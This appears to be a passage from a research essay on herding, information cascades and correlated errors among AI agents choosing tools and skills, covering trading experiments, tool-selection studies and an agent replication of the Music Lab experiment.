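In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and participants trade one at a time. Each gets a private signal, white or blue, that is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier trades and the current price, which starts at 50. Before learning the colour, participants state what they would do if it were white and if it were blue. If they would make the same trade either way, the researchers count it as a cascade trade.

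Hansen and Lee gave this task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, models from 2024 or early 2025. They ran three versions of the market, in which the price adjusts to each trade fully, slowly or not at all. When the price adjusts fully, it already reflects what earlier traders knew, so following one's own signal is always best. In the other two versions, joining the crowd can be more profitable.

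| How the price responds to trades | Followed own signal: professionals | Followed own signal: models | Cascade trades: professionals | Cascade trades: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts fully | 46% | 61% | 19% | 9% |
| Adjusts slowly | 51% | 97% | 12% | 0% |
| Stays fixed | No data | Over 99% | No data | Under 1% |

Hansen and Lee summarize the human cascade rate as around 20%, but that figure fits only the market with full adjustment. In a later presentation of the work, Hansen and Lee (2026) report that herding, meaning cascade trades that followed the crowd, made up only about 5% of the professionals' decisions in one market and 6% in the other. Many of their other cascade trades went against the crowd, as did all of the models' cascade trades.

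The models also differed widely, which the averages do not show. With full price adjustment, Llama followed its signal in 98% of decisions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so in 37% and 38%, less often than the professionals. These two models often followed one colour and declined to trade on the other.

The fixed-price market is the most like a skill registry, because a skill doesn't get more expensive as more agents install it. It is also close to the cascade model in the last section, where a rational agent should copy once one side is two choices ahead. The AI models hardly ever copied, although copying would have been the better choice about a third of the time.

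The models' written reasoning shows why. In nearly two thirds of decisions, they valued the asset from the signal alone, leaving out the earlier trades. In one round of the slow market, for example, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had not traded, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, so it would sell on blue. With the earlier trades included, the asset was worth 96 after white and 83 after blue, so the right decision was to buy in both cases.

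This mistake costs the trader money but helps everyone who comes later, because the total is then a sum of independent tests. The survey describes a milder version of this effect, in which a few people who overrate their own information make the crowd more accurate.

But a single line of instruction may remove this benefit. When Hansen and Lee told the models in which rounds theory favoured herding, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the slow market and 44% in the fixed-price one. Their average expected payoff in the slow market rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Operators therefore have a reason to add such a line, and the find-skills text already includes a cruder one, a preference for skills with 1,000 installs. That preference always applies, whereas Hansen and Lee gave their advice only when it was correct.

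The experiment supports the optimists on one point, that these models didn't copy unless told to. It is weaker evidence on whether agents have better private signals than people, because every agent was given its signal, with a fixed accuracy stated in the instructions. An agent choosing a skill has to decide whether to run a test and how far to trust the result. Some of the models also misread the evidence they were given. When Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the more advanced model, was unaffected, so newer models may not have this weakness.

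Another limit is that the experiments took place in calm conditions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) points out that no experiment has tested whether agents defer to each other more under stress.

### Markets made up of model traders

If agents think for themselves, a market of agents should keep prices close to what an asset is worth. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Trading* with a share that paid an average of 0.7 units per period, while cash earned 5% interest. The share was therefore worth 0.7/0.05 = 14 units, and the experimenters bought it back for 14 at the end. Human traders are known to produce bubbles in markets like this.

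Henning and colleagues filled each market with 20 copies of one model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o typically kept the price within one unit of 14, while the average price in 19 human markets was typically about 21 units off. Only these two of the six models behaved as theory recommends. Grok-2 and Mistral Large produced a bubble and a crash, the price kept rising with GPT-3.5, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before recovering. When all six models traded together, prices stayed near 14 in two of three markets and formed a bubble in the third.

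Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran a nearly identical market with fourteen newer models and found that they still showed familiar human habits. The agents expected recent price movements to continue, and they sold their winners too readily while holding on to their losers. During bubbles, they wrote explicitly about chasing momentum and riding the bubble. Prompts designed to suppress these habits made bubbles smaller, and prompts that encouraged them made bubbles larger.

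Neither market closely resembles a registry. Every trader could calculate the right price from the instructions, so the experiments test whether agents act on a value they already know, whereas finding out the value is the harder part of choosing a tool. Traders may also buy an overpriced asset to resell it at a higher price, but nobody installs a skill for that reason. Agents could still extrapolate from past growth when choosing skills, because they may read recent growth in the "hot" view on skills.sh as a sign of quality.

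*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Fin-Bias, a study in which models copied analyst ratings that appeared in their context. This seems to be the opposite of what Hansen and Lee found. The difference may be because an agent reading a list of trades has to work out what the other traders knew, whereas an analyst's "buy" is already a conclusion. If so, the wording around an install count could matter a great deal, since a bare "40,000" is more like a list of trades and "battle-tested" is more like a rating. Ren and colleagues say that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

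### Who pays for the test

Even excellent tests do little to correct a ranking if few agents run them. In the last section's example with γ = 2, 80% of independent agents preferred B, and B could escape from a low share once more than 22.5% of agents chose independently. If perfect tests led every independent agent to choose B, that threshold would fall only to about 17%. If the other agents always take the top result, perfect tests lower the threshold from 62.5% to 50%. The optimistic view therefore requires a large share of agents to run tests, and it isn't obvious that testing is worthwhile for those agents.

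*Social Learning with Costly Search* (Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2016) studies a crowd in which private information is costly. *Collective Search in Networks* (Lomys, 2023), which extends that model, sets out how each person decides. People see which options earlier people took, but not which ones they examined. Examining one option is free and reveals exactly how good it is. They examine the other only if the expected improvement is at least as large as the cost, then take the best option they have examined.

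Mueller-Frank and Pai proved that such a crowd learns which option is best if and only if some people's costs can be arbitrarily close to zero. If they can, a late arrival's chance of choosing badly is roughly inversely proportional to the number of people who came before. A minimum cost for everyone, however small, prevents complete learning. According to the survey, even a slight cost also prevents it in the cascade model, and unbounded signals don't help, because people eventually stop collecting them.

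As the ranking improves, an agent has less reason to check it. Suppose the popularity counts already make it 95% likely that tool A is sound, and that a faulty tool would cost the user $10 in cleaning up wrong invoices. Without a test, the expected loss is 5% of $10, or 50 cents. A perfect test would save that much, and a test that misses some faults would save less. An agent whose test costs 20 cents should still run it. But once the chance of a fault drops below 2%, the test costs more than it can save, and a sensible agent installs A without testing it.

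Each agent counts only its own savings. If a thousand more users are about to install A on the same evidence, a warning to all of them would be worth up to $500, their combined expected loss. The agent that runs the test receives at most 50 cents of that. This is the herd externality again, except that here the agent never collects the information it would otherwise have kept to itself.

The calculation assumes that agents know how much evidence the counts provide. In a rational cascade, the chance that the popular tool is the better one is only about 75%, so if the wrong choice costs $10, a perfect test is worth up to $2.50. An agent that treats 40,000 installs as 40,000 independent opinions thinks the same test is worth nothing, so it stops testing where testing would be most useful.

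Agents may not do this calculation. In the Federal Reserve experiment, changing the stakes barely changed how the models behaved. Under slow price adjustment, they followed their signals in 97% of decisions when the experimental currency was worthless and in 95% when each unit was worth a million pounds. An agent instructed to try three invoices before installing anything may simply do so, whether or not the test is worth the money. The economic argument then applies to the person who writes the instructions and pays the bill.

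### Cheaper tests and shared results

Optimists can accept all of this and reply that tests are getting cheaper. An agent stops testing when the chance of a fault falls below the cost of a test divided by the loss from a bad tool. If a test costs 20 cents and a bad tool loses the user $10, that threshold is 2%. If the test costs one cent, the threshold is 0.1%. Under the theorem, any minimum cost prevents complete correction, but a user would hardly notice an error rate of one in a thousand. This reply is strongest where mistakes are expensive, as with software that handles payments. It is weaker for a skill that formats release notes, where a bad choice may cost only a few cents and even a one-cent test is hard to justify.

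Agents also have a reason to resume testing when tools change. If each new release has a 10% chance of breaking a sound tool, a release raises the chance of a fault in A from 5% to 14.5%, so a test is then worth up to $1.45. But renewed testing doesn't guarantee a good result. In the survey's example, there is a 5% chance that the other option becomes better after a hundred people have chosen. Yet the crowd switches more than 9% of the time, because people who return to their own weak signals sometimes start a new cascade on the wrong option.

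Sharing test results would change more than making tests cheaper would. *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* compares a crowd that sees earlier choices with one that sees the private signals behind them. When people can see the signals, the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of people, even for the bell-curve signals that make the expected wait infinite when people see only choices. A shared test also needs to be run only once, so a 20-cent test used by a thousand agents costs each of them a fiftieth of a cent.

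Someone still has to run the first test, and each agent has a reason to wait because everyone can read the published result. The survey describes a model in which people can delay their choice and only they know how good their own information is. Everyone waits until the best-informed person acts, then all the others copy at once, so they all rely on one person's signal. Agents could likewise wait for another to spend the 20 cents on a test, then treat the first result as final. A registry or a large company that runs many agents would have less reason to wait, because it would keep more of the savings itself.

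Lomys found another solution, which works even when nobody can test for free. It requires some agents that never see what others chose and therefore have more to gain from testing. If other agents can see these isolated agents' choices separately, they can use the split between A and B to decide which tool to look at first. Later agents can then do as well by imitation as an agent with the cheapest possible test would do alone. The isolated agents can be a shrinking share of the total, as long as they keep arriving. But a leaderboard that adds their installs to everyone else's removes this benefit.

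The easiest information to collect may come from ordinary use. An agent that has run A on a folder of invoices can often tell whether the tables came out right, and reporting the outcome would take almost no extra work. Popular tools would get most of the reports, but a less popular one wouldn't need many. If one in ten of B's 400 installs led to a report, the 40 reports would be enough to tell a tool that fails on 5% of folders from one that fails on 30%. The install event on skills.sh, however, has no field for whether the skill worked.

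## The view that shared models, not shared counts, make agents agree

Both views so far assume that agents pay attention to counts. The third view is that agents agree mostly because they share models. Developers build most agents on a small number of language models, and two copies of one model will often pick the same tool for the same task. On this view, agents would install much the same tools even if a registry hid its counts.

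### Two firms and one algorithm

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that one shock could make them all fail together, as one disease can destroy a field of identical plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved, under fairly mild conditions, that however good the evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm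 does better by adopting, whatever the other firm does, even though both would be better off if they had kept their evaluators.

Sharing the algorithm hurts whichever firm hires second, because that firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own evaluator instead, that evaluator's first choice would often still be available, and would on average be better than the algorithm's second. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two jobs to fill, which should hire its top candidate and then rank the rest again the next day. The paradox requires an algorithm that is only moderately better than the evaluators. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, its top two choices are the two best people, so a separate evaluation can't improve on them.

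The theorem doesn't transfer directly to skills, because a hire takes a candidate off the market, while any number of agents can install the same skill. Later work also gives less reason for alarm about hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there, though it leaves open the question of harm in other models of monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that every employer rejects the same person. But the basic point about information still applies to skills, because a second independent ranking, even a less accurate one, contains information that a second copy of the first ranking lacks.

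### What 1,000 correlated judgements are worth

A formula from survey statistics measures the information lost to correlation. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for language models' votes, and the same steps work for installs.

Let n agents each judge which of two tools is better, and write each judgement as 1 for A or 0 for B. Every judgement has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The share of agents that favour A is the average of these n numbers. The variance of their sum is n variances plus n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, and averaging divides it by n²:

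[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

An average of m independent judgements would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 agents and ρ = 0.3, the denominator is 300.7, so the agents' judgements are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones. Adding more agents hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 3.3.

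| Correlation ρ | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | 40,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 99.8 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small experiment, reduces 40,000 installs to about 100 judgements.

Anyone who takes the count at face value will therefore be far too confident. Suppose 600 of 1,000 agents choose A. If the agents judged independently and the two tools were equally good, a lead this large would almost never arise by chance, since it is more than six standard errors from an even split. With ρ = 0.3, the same lead is about a third of one standard error, so it is very weak evidence that A is better. Agents running on a different model would add much more information than more copies of the same one. If half of the 1,000 agents ran on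 a second model whose judgements were unrelated to the first's, the effective number would double to about 6.6.

Even the effective number can overstate a crowd's accuracy. Suppose each agent follows its model's built-in leaning 55% of the time and its own test otherwise, and that the leaning and the test are each right 70% of the time. Any two agents' judgements then have a correlation of about 0.3 (0.55 × 0.55). The majority of 1,000 such agents almost always goes with the leaning, so it is wrong 30% of the time, as often as a single agent. A majority of three independent agents would be wrong only 21.6% of the time.

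### How alike the models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree whenever both are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that they share a weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong answers per question, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

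Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. They found the same of more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. This is a problem for the optimists' view in the last section, because as models improve, each agent may choose better while their combined choices provide less independent evidence.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula above to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. Kohli gives a figure of 5.8 for people on the same items. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the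 best single model 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct answer was defined by majority opinion.

The correlation is higher still in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, so the three forecasts together provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation comes from the questions, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

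*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) has the measurement closest to choosing software. It estimates that five models' verdicts on each package are worth about 1.6 independent ones. This is probably too low. The method compares how much the number of "yes" votes varies across all packages with how much it would vary if the models voted independently. Five flawless models would all say yes to the same packages and no to the rest, so the method would count them as a single evaluation. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains how to avoid this by measuring the correlation separately among items with the same true answer.

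None of these studies measured ρ for agents that choose skills. It could be lower when agents run real tests, because each agent would try the tools on different invoices. It could also be higher, because most of these studies compared different models, while thousands of agents may run on the same model.

### Five services that do the same job

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested whether models spread their choices among equally suitable tools. They began with a large catalogue of online services from the marketplace RapidAPI and picked common tasks such as weather forecasting and translation. For each task they used text similarity to find candidate services, had GPT-4 flag any that couldn't do the job, and checked the rest by hand. This gave ten groups of five services. GPT-4 then wrote 100 requests per group that any of the five could satisfy.

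The models received each service's name, description and parameters, but no usage figures. Because models tend to favour whatever comes first in a list, Blankenstein and colleagues ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every service came first once.

Each model's score was the share of its choices that would have to move to other services to produce an even split. With five services, a model that always chose the same one would score 80%. The seven models' average scores ranged from 25% to 37%. A score of 32%, for example, could mean one service gets 52% of requests and the other four get 12% each. List position had effects of a similar size, with scores from 17% to 50%, and mattered most where no service was a clear favourite.

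Five of the models, from five different companies, tended to favour the same services. GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, an older open model trained to use tools, had different favourites. This is good evidence for the third view, because the models could not see a ranking or observe each other.

Blankenstein and colleagues found that the best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a service's description resembled the request. Still, the seven features they measured explained less than 40% of the variation in how often models chose each service. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular service in each group, about a third of Gemini's choices changed.

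To test the effect of training, they also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million additional tokens of text that kept mentioning one service. The service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.2% a third of the way through, then levelled off at 12.8%. Exposure in training can therefore create a preference, but it didn't make this service the favourite.

Blankenstein and colleagues didn't measure whether some services were faster or more reliable, so the uneven choices aren't necessarily bad. They evened out the choices by having a small model list the services that can handle the request, then having software pick one of them at random. This reduced GPT-4.1 mini's average score for service and position bias from 38% to 9%, but it also discards any correct information the model had about which service is better.

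### What coding agents choose when nobody names a tool

*BiasBusters* used little-known services and short requests, but studies of coding models show similar habits with well-known tools. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) gave eight models descriptions of five projects for which fast languages such as C++ or Rust would be the best choice. Three of the models used Python for four of the projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents making real contributions mostly used libraries that are already common in each language, such as React in TypeScript and pandas in Python. This is weaker evidence of the models' own preferences, because agents working on an existing project often have to use whatever its developers chose.

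The most detailed data on new projects comes from Amplifying, which sells benchmarking to makers of developer tools and so has a commercial interest in showing that agents' choices matter. Its studies measure what agents pick, not whether the picks are good. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (2026), Ong and Vikati ran Anthropic's coding agent on four small starter projects using three Claude models. They sent 2,430 prompts such as "how do i deploy this?", none of which named a tool, and reset the project after each prompt. Claude Code itself then searched each answer for a main recommendation and found one in 2,073 of them.

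In some categories, Claude Code almost always chose the same tool: GitHub Actions for 94% of automated build and test set-ups, Stripe for 91% of payment systems, and Vercel for every JavaScript deployment. Ong and Vikati report that the three models had the same top choice in 18 of 20 categories. That figure overstates the agreement, because in one project the models chose different tools in four of those 18 categories, including the library that connects the program to its database.

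Popularity alone doesn't explain these choices. Redux, a long-established library for managing an application's state, was never the main pick in 88 answers, although the models mentioned it 23 times. For the database library, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma 79% of the time, while the newer Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle, a more recent alternative. A model update can therefore shift many installs at once, which would look on a leaderboard as if thousands of developers had changed their minds.

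Claude Code wrote its own code instead of choosing a tool in 12% of the February answers, and Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports a figure of 21.4% for the newer Claude Fable 5. Popularity counts such as download totals don't record these decisions.

Agents from different companies agree less on named products. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, found that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code had the same favourite in 7 of 12 categories, but in 6 of those the favourite was custom code. Codex recommended Statsig, which OpenAI had acquired, in 27% of answers about switching features on and off, and Claude Code never did. Claude Code recommended Bun, which Anthropic had acquired, in 63% of answers about JavaScript runtimes, compared with 13% for Codex. Ong notes that documentation or training data could explain these gaps without deliberate steering.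 But in a separate comparison, Amplifying found that both agents recommended Ruff in all 90 answers about tools that check Python code for mistakes.

Agreement between models is easier to judge when compared with how often a model repeats its own answer. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, compared Claude Sonnet 5 with two Chinese models, each running in its own company's coding agent. Any two of the models had the same top pick for about 60% of English prompts. GLM-5.2 matched its own earlier answer only 65% of the time, so it agreed with the other models almost as often as with itself. But when Ong and Vikati asked the same questions in Chinese, GLM-5.2's top pick changed 61% of the time. Shared preferences can therefore depend on details such as the language of the request.

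### Separating shared leanings from herding

None of these studies cleanly tested what agents do without popularity signals. In the comparison with the Chinese models, for example, two of the three agents could search the web and might have looked up download counts. A cleaner test would take the one described earlier, in which fresh agents choose with the counts hidden or shuffled, and add a third group that sees the true counts.

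Suppose 80% of agents choose A when the counts are hidden, 84% when they see its true lead, and 76% when A's and B's counts are swapped. Most of the agreement is then present without the counts, which shift choices by only four points either way. If the figures were 50%, 80% and 20%, herding would explain nearly all of the agreement. Swapping the counts matters because A's true lead may coincide with other advantages, such as a better description, and the swap separates the effect of the counts from the effect of those advantages.

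The researchers would also have to randomise the order of the list. A leaderboard sorted by installs still reveals which tool is most popular after its operator deletes the numbers, and *BiasBusters* shows that position alone can change many choices. A model may have learned in training that A is popular, so the experiment should include tools that are too new to appear in its training data. Agreement of 80% with the counts hidden could arise because the models share a bias or because A is better, and only an independent test of the tools can distinguish these explanations.

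### Would hiding the counts change much?

The view's practical claim is plausible for established tools. An agent that chooses Stripe in nine answers out of ten without seeing a count has little room to be swayed by one. The claim is weaker for skills, because many are newer than the models that choose among them, so agents can't have learned to prefer them by name, and because find-skills sends agents to the leaderboard before they search. Counts may also matter more among similar tools, since the models in *BiasBusters* relied more on list position when they had no strong favourite. A later section covers experiments that measure the effect of counts directly by varying the popularity figures.

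Shared leanings and visible counts can also amplify each other. In the earlier model with γ = 2, if half of all agents ignore the counts and split evenly between A and B, the leaderboard also splits evenly. If the shared model of those agents instead leans slightly towards A, so that 60% of them choose it, the agents that follow the counts magnify this lead. A's share then settles at 75% (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9, because the followers choose A 90% of the time when its share is 75%), compared with 60% from the leaning alone and 50% from the counts alone.

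Hiding the counts in this example would reduce A's share from 75% to 60%. B's developers would gain substantially, but A would still lead, even if B were the better tool. So the third view explains why A leads, but not the full size of its lead. The models' leaning toward A may also grow over time, because agents that keep installing A add to the public code that later models learn from.

Shared leanings also weaken the case for self-correction. In the earlier sections, agents that ignored popularity pulled the ranking back towards what agents would choose independently. If those agents all run on the same model, they pull it towards that model's leaning. Even if every agent ignored the counts, A would keep its 60%. B could overtake it only if enough agents ran on models with different leanings, or tested both tools and trusted the results over their first preference.

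## Do agent populations run away when they see their own counts?

As the last section described, comparing the choices of agents that see the counts with those of agents that don't could separate herding from shared leanings. In 2026, researchers at Cornell and Stanford ran a test of this kind with songs instead of tools. They took the design from a well-known experiment on people, so the results also give some idea of whether agents herd more than humans do.

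### Eight versions of the same music chart

In the original experiment, known as Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, visited an online market with 48 songs by unknown bands (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). Visitors could listen to any song, rate it and download it. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the rest also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

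The researchers divided the visitors who saw download counts among eight separate "worlds". Every world started with zero downloads, and visitors saw only the counts from their own world. If success depended only on the songs and the audience, all eight worlds should have produced much the same hits. In a ninth world, visitors saw no counts and chose independently. The researchers used a song's share of downloads in that world as the measure of its quality.

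Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random positions, then in a single column with the most downloaded song on top, much like a skill leaderboard. Both times, downloads were more unequal in every world with counts than in the world without them, and the worlds with counts differed more from each other than independent groups did. Sorting by downloads made both effects larger. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

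A follow-up experiment with 12,207 people was a more severe test of whether popularity runs away from quality. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) let two worlds run for a while and then reversed the download chart. The most downloaded song moved to the bottom with the lowest count, the least downloaded song moved to the top with the highest, and the 46 songs in between were reversed in the same way. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the songs with the most appeal eventually recovered.

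### Why the human charts recovered

Both experiments ended while the charts were still changing. In a reanalysis, van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that they were changing for the better. The argument starts from a simple condition. For a worse option A to keep its lead, the next person must choose A with a probability at least as high as A's current share:

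P(next person chooses A) ≥ A's share of choices so far.

For A's lead to last, it must not only influence the people who choose next but also produce an equally large or larger majority among them. Suppose only 15% of people would choose A on their own, but by chance 95% of the early choosers did. If later people give equal weight to their own preference and to the count, 55% of them choose A. Once this second group is as large as the first, A's overall share is down to 75%, so only 45% of the next group choose A. In the earlier model, this is an independent share of a = 0.5 with steepness γ = 1.

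The upside-down chart fits this pattern. Swapping the counts within 24 pairs of songs put the lower-quality song ahead in 20 of them, and that lead shrank in all 20. Even the song that had dropped from first place to last recovered. Among the second half of listeners after the swap, it got 75 downloads in one world, while the song that had replaced it in first place got 74. In the other world, the totals were 99 and 58.

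Van de Rijt also split the downloads in each of the 16 original Music Lab worlds into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of them, the later half matched the quality ranking more closely. In the worlds with a random grid, the match was eventually about as close as it would have been for an independent group of the same size. In the worlds with a sorted list, it still fell some way short of that level, so recovery was slower where position reinforced the counts.

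One reason for the recovery may be that people decided separately which songs to listen to and which to download. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) modelled the same data and found that the counts affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Suppose song A has ten times as many downloads as song B, so people listen to it ten times as often. If they download A after one hearing in ten and B after one in two, A gets two thirds of the new downloads, and its share of the total falls from 91%.

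Van de Rijt's reanalysis considers only settings where nothing stops people from looking at unpopular options. A visitor could scroll to the end of a list of 48 songs, but an agent that reads only the first page of a directory with more than 100,000 skills will never see most of them.

### The same experiment with agents

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated Music Lab with 13 language models. The researchers generated 48 new songs, so no model could have learned from its training data which ones were popular. The agents read titles and lyrics but heard no audio. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres.

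Each agent acted once, in two stages. It first saw all 48 song titles and picked exactly four. It then read the lyrics of those four songs and decided whether to recommend each one.

Each model had 17 worlds:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, which saw the titles in random order and no counts
- eight worlds of 720 agents each, which saw the number of earlier recommendations beside every title, still in random order
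- eight worlds of 720 agents each, which saw the same counts with the titles sorted from most to least recommended

This comes to 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. In the worlds with counts, agents saw them at both stages, and every recommendation raised the count that the next agent saw.

The main measure is divergence, which is how far the recommendations in a world with counts moved away from those in the independent world. Let p(i) be song i's share of recommendations in the world with counts, and q(i) its share in the independent world. The divergence is

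D = Σ p(i) × log[p(i) / q(i)],

summed over all 48 songs. It is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. If two songs split recommendations evenly without counts and 90 to 10 with them, D is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). Hashemi and colleagues added half a recommendation to every song's total before calculating the shares, because a song with none would otherwise make D infinite.

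Unpredictability measures how much the eight worlds differed from each other. For each song, it takes the difference in share between two worlds and averages this over all 28 pairs of worlds:

u(i) = average of |p_j(i) − p_k(i)| over all pairs of worlds j and k.

The overall figure U is the average of u(i) over the 48 songs. Multiplying U by 24 makes it easier to interpret, because the result is the fraction of recommendations that would have to move to a different song to make two typical worlds match. (The differences add up to 48U, and each move closes a gap at both ends.)

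### How far the agents followed the counts

Counts changed the choices of all 13 models. On average, agents' divergence was about nine times the human figure when they saw counts in random order, and four times when the list was sorted. The multiple was smaller for the sorted list because sorting increased people's divergence far more than it increased agents' divergence.

In the sorted worlds, U averaged 0.0239, which means 57% of recommendations would have to move to other songs for two worlds with the same model and songs to match. For two random halves of an independent world, the figure was 7%. The agents' tastes were therefore stable until they could see what other agents had recommended.

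The averages include both reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and non-reasoning models, which diverged much further. With counts in random order, the eight non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models, and with a sorted list, 3.2 times as far. They were also nearly twice as unpredictable. GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence in the sorted worlds, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

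The table compares people with seven of the models. The capability score comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, scientific reasoning and other skills. The other columns are correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Population | Capability score | Match with independent choices, random order | Match with independent choices, sorted list | Match between first 30 and later choosers, sorted list |
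|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | n/a | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Popularity clearly ran away in the Gemma 3 4B worlds. The first 30 agents effectively determined the chart for the other 690, and their choices had little to do with what the same model preferred when it saw no counts.

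The three most capable models behaved differently. With a sorted list, their charts matched their independent choices better than people's charts matched theirs, but their divergence was no lower than the human level. This is possible because divergence also rises when existing favourites become more dominant. For these models, the counts mostly widened the leads in an existing ranking, as in the earlier example where a shared leaning of 60% grew to 75%.

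The experiment also supports the view that shared models make agents agree, and herding adds a good deal to that agreement. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all songs do equally well to nearly 1 when all the success goes to one song. Without counts, it averaged 0.45 for the models, compared with 0.19 for people, so agents already concentrated on a few songs despite their varied personas. With counts, the models' coefficient rose to 0.71 when songs were in random order and 0.79 when they were sorted.

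For the same reason, the independent world in the human experiment reflects the tastes of many listeners, while in the agents' version it reflects only one model's preferences.

### Did the agents' charts correct themselves?

Hashemi and colleagues tested the agents for self-correction in the same way, by comparing the earlier and later halves of each world with the independent ranking. People's charts had improved in 15 of 16 worlds, but the agents' charts improved in some worlds and got worse in others. With a sorted list, their average change was close to zero.

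The second stage may explain the difference. People downloaded the songs they liked after hearing them, so a good song had a fair chance each time someone played it. The agents could still see the counts while they read the lyrics, and Hashemi and colleagues write that the agents then also assessed songs with an early lead more favourably. In the example above, A gets ten times as much attention as B but loses ground because fewer people download it after listening. If A's high count made agents as willing to recommend it as B, A would keep its 91% share indefinitely. Hiding the counts at the second stage would be a simple way to test this.

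These results don't rule out that the agents' charts would eventually recover. The most capable models started close to their independent rankings, so they had less room to improve. Slow recovery would also be hard to detect in a world of only 720 agents. In the earlier model with proportional copying and one independent choice in ten, for example, doubling the total number of choices closes only about 7% of the gap.

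When agents could assess 12 songs instead of four, average divergence in the sorted worlds fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell for every model. But the worlds remained almost as different from each other, with 48% of recommendations needing to move to make them match, down from 57%. Making the non-reasoning models' output less random didn't reduce their average divergence, which rose slightly.

### How much the comparison with people can show

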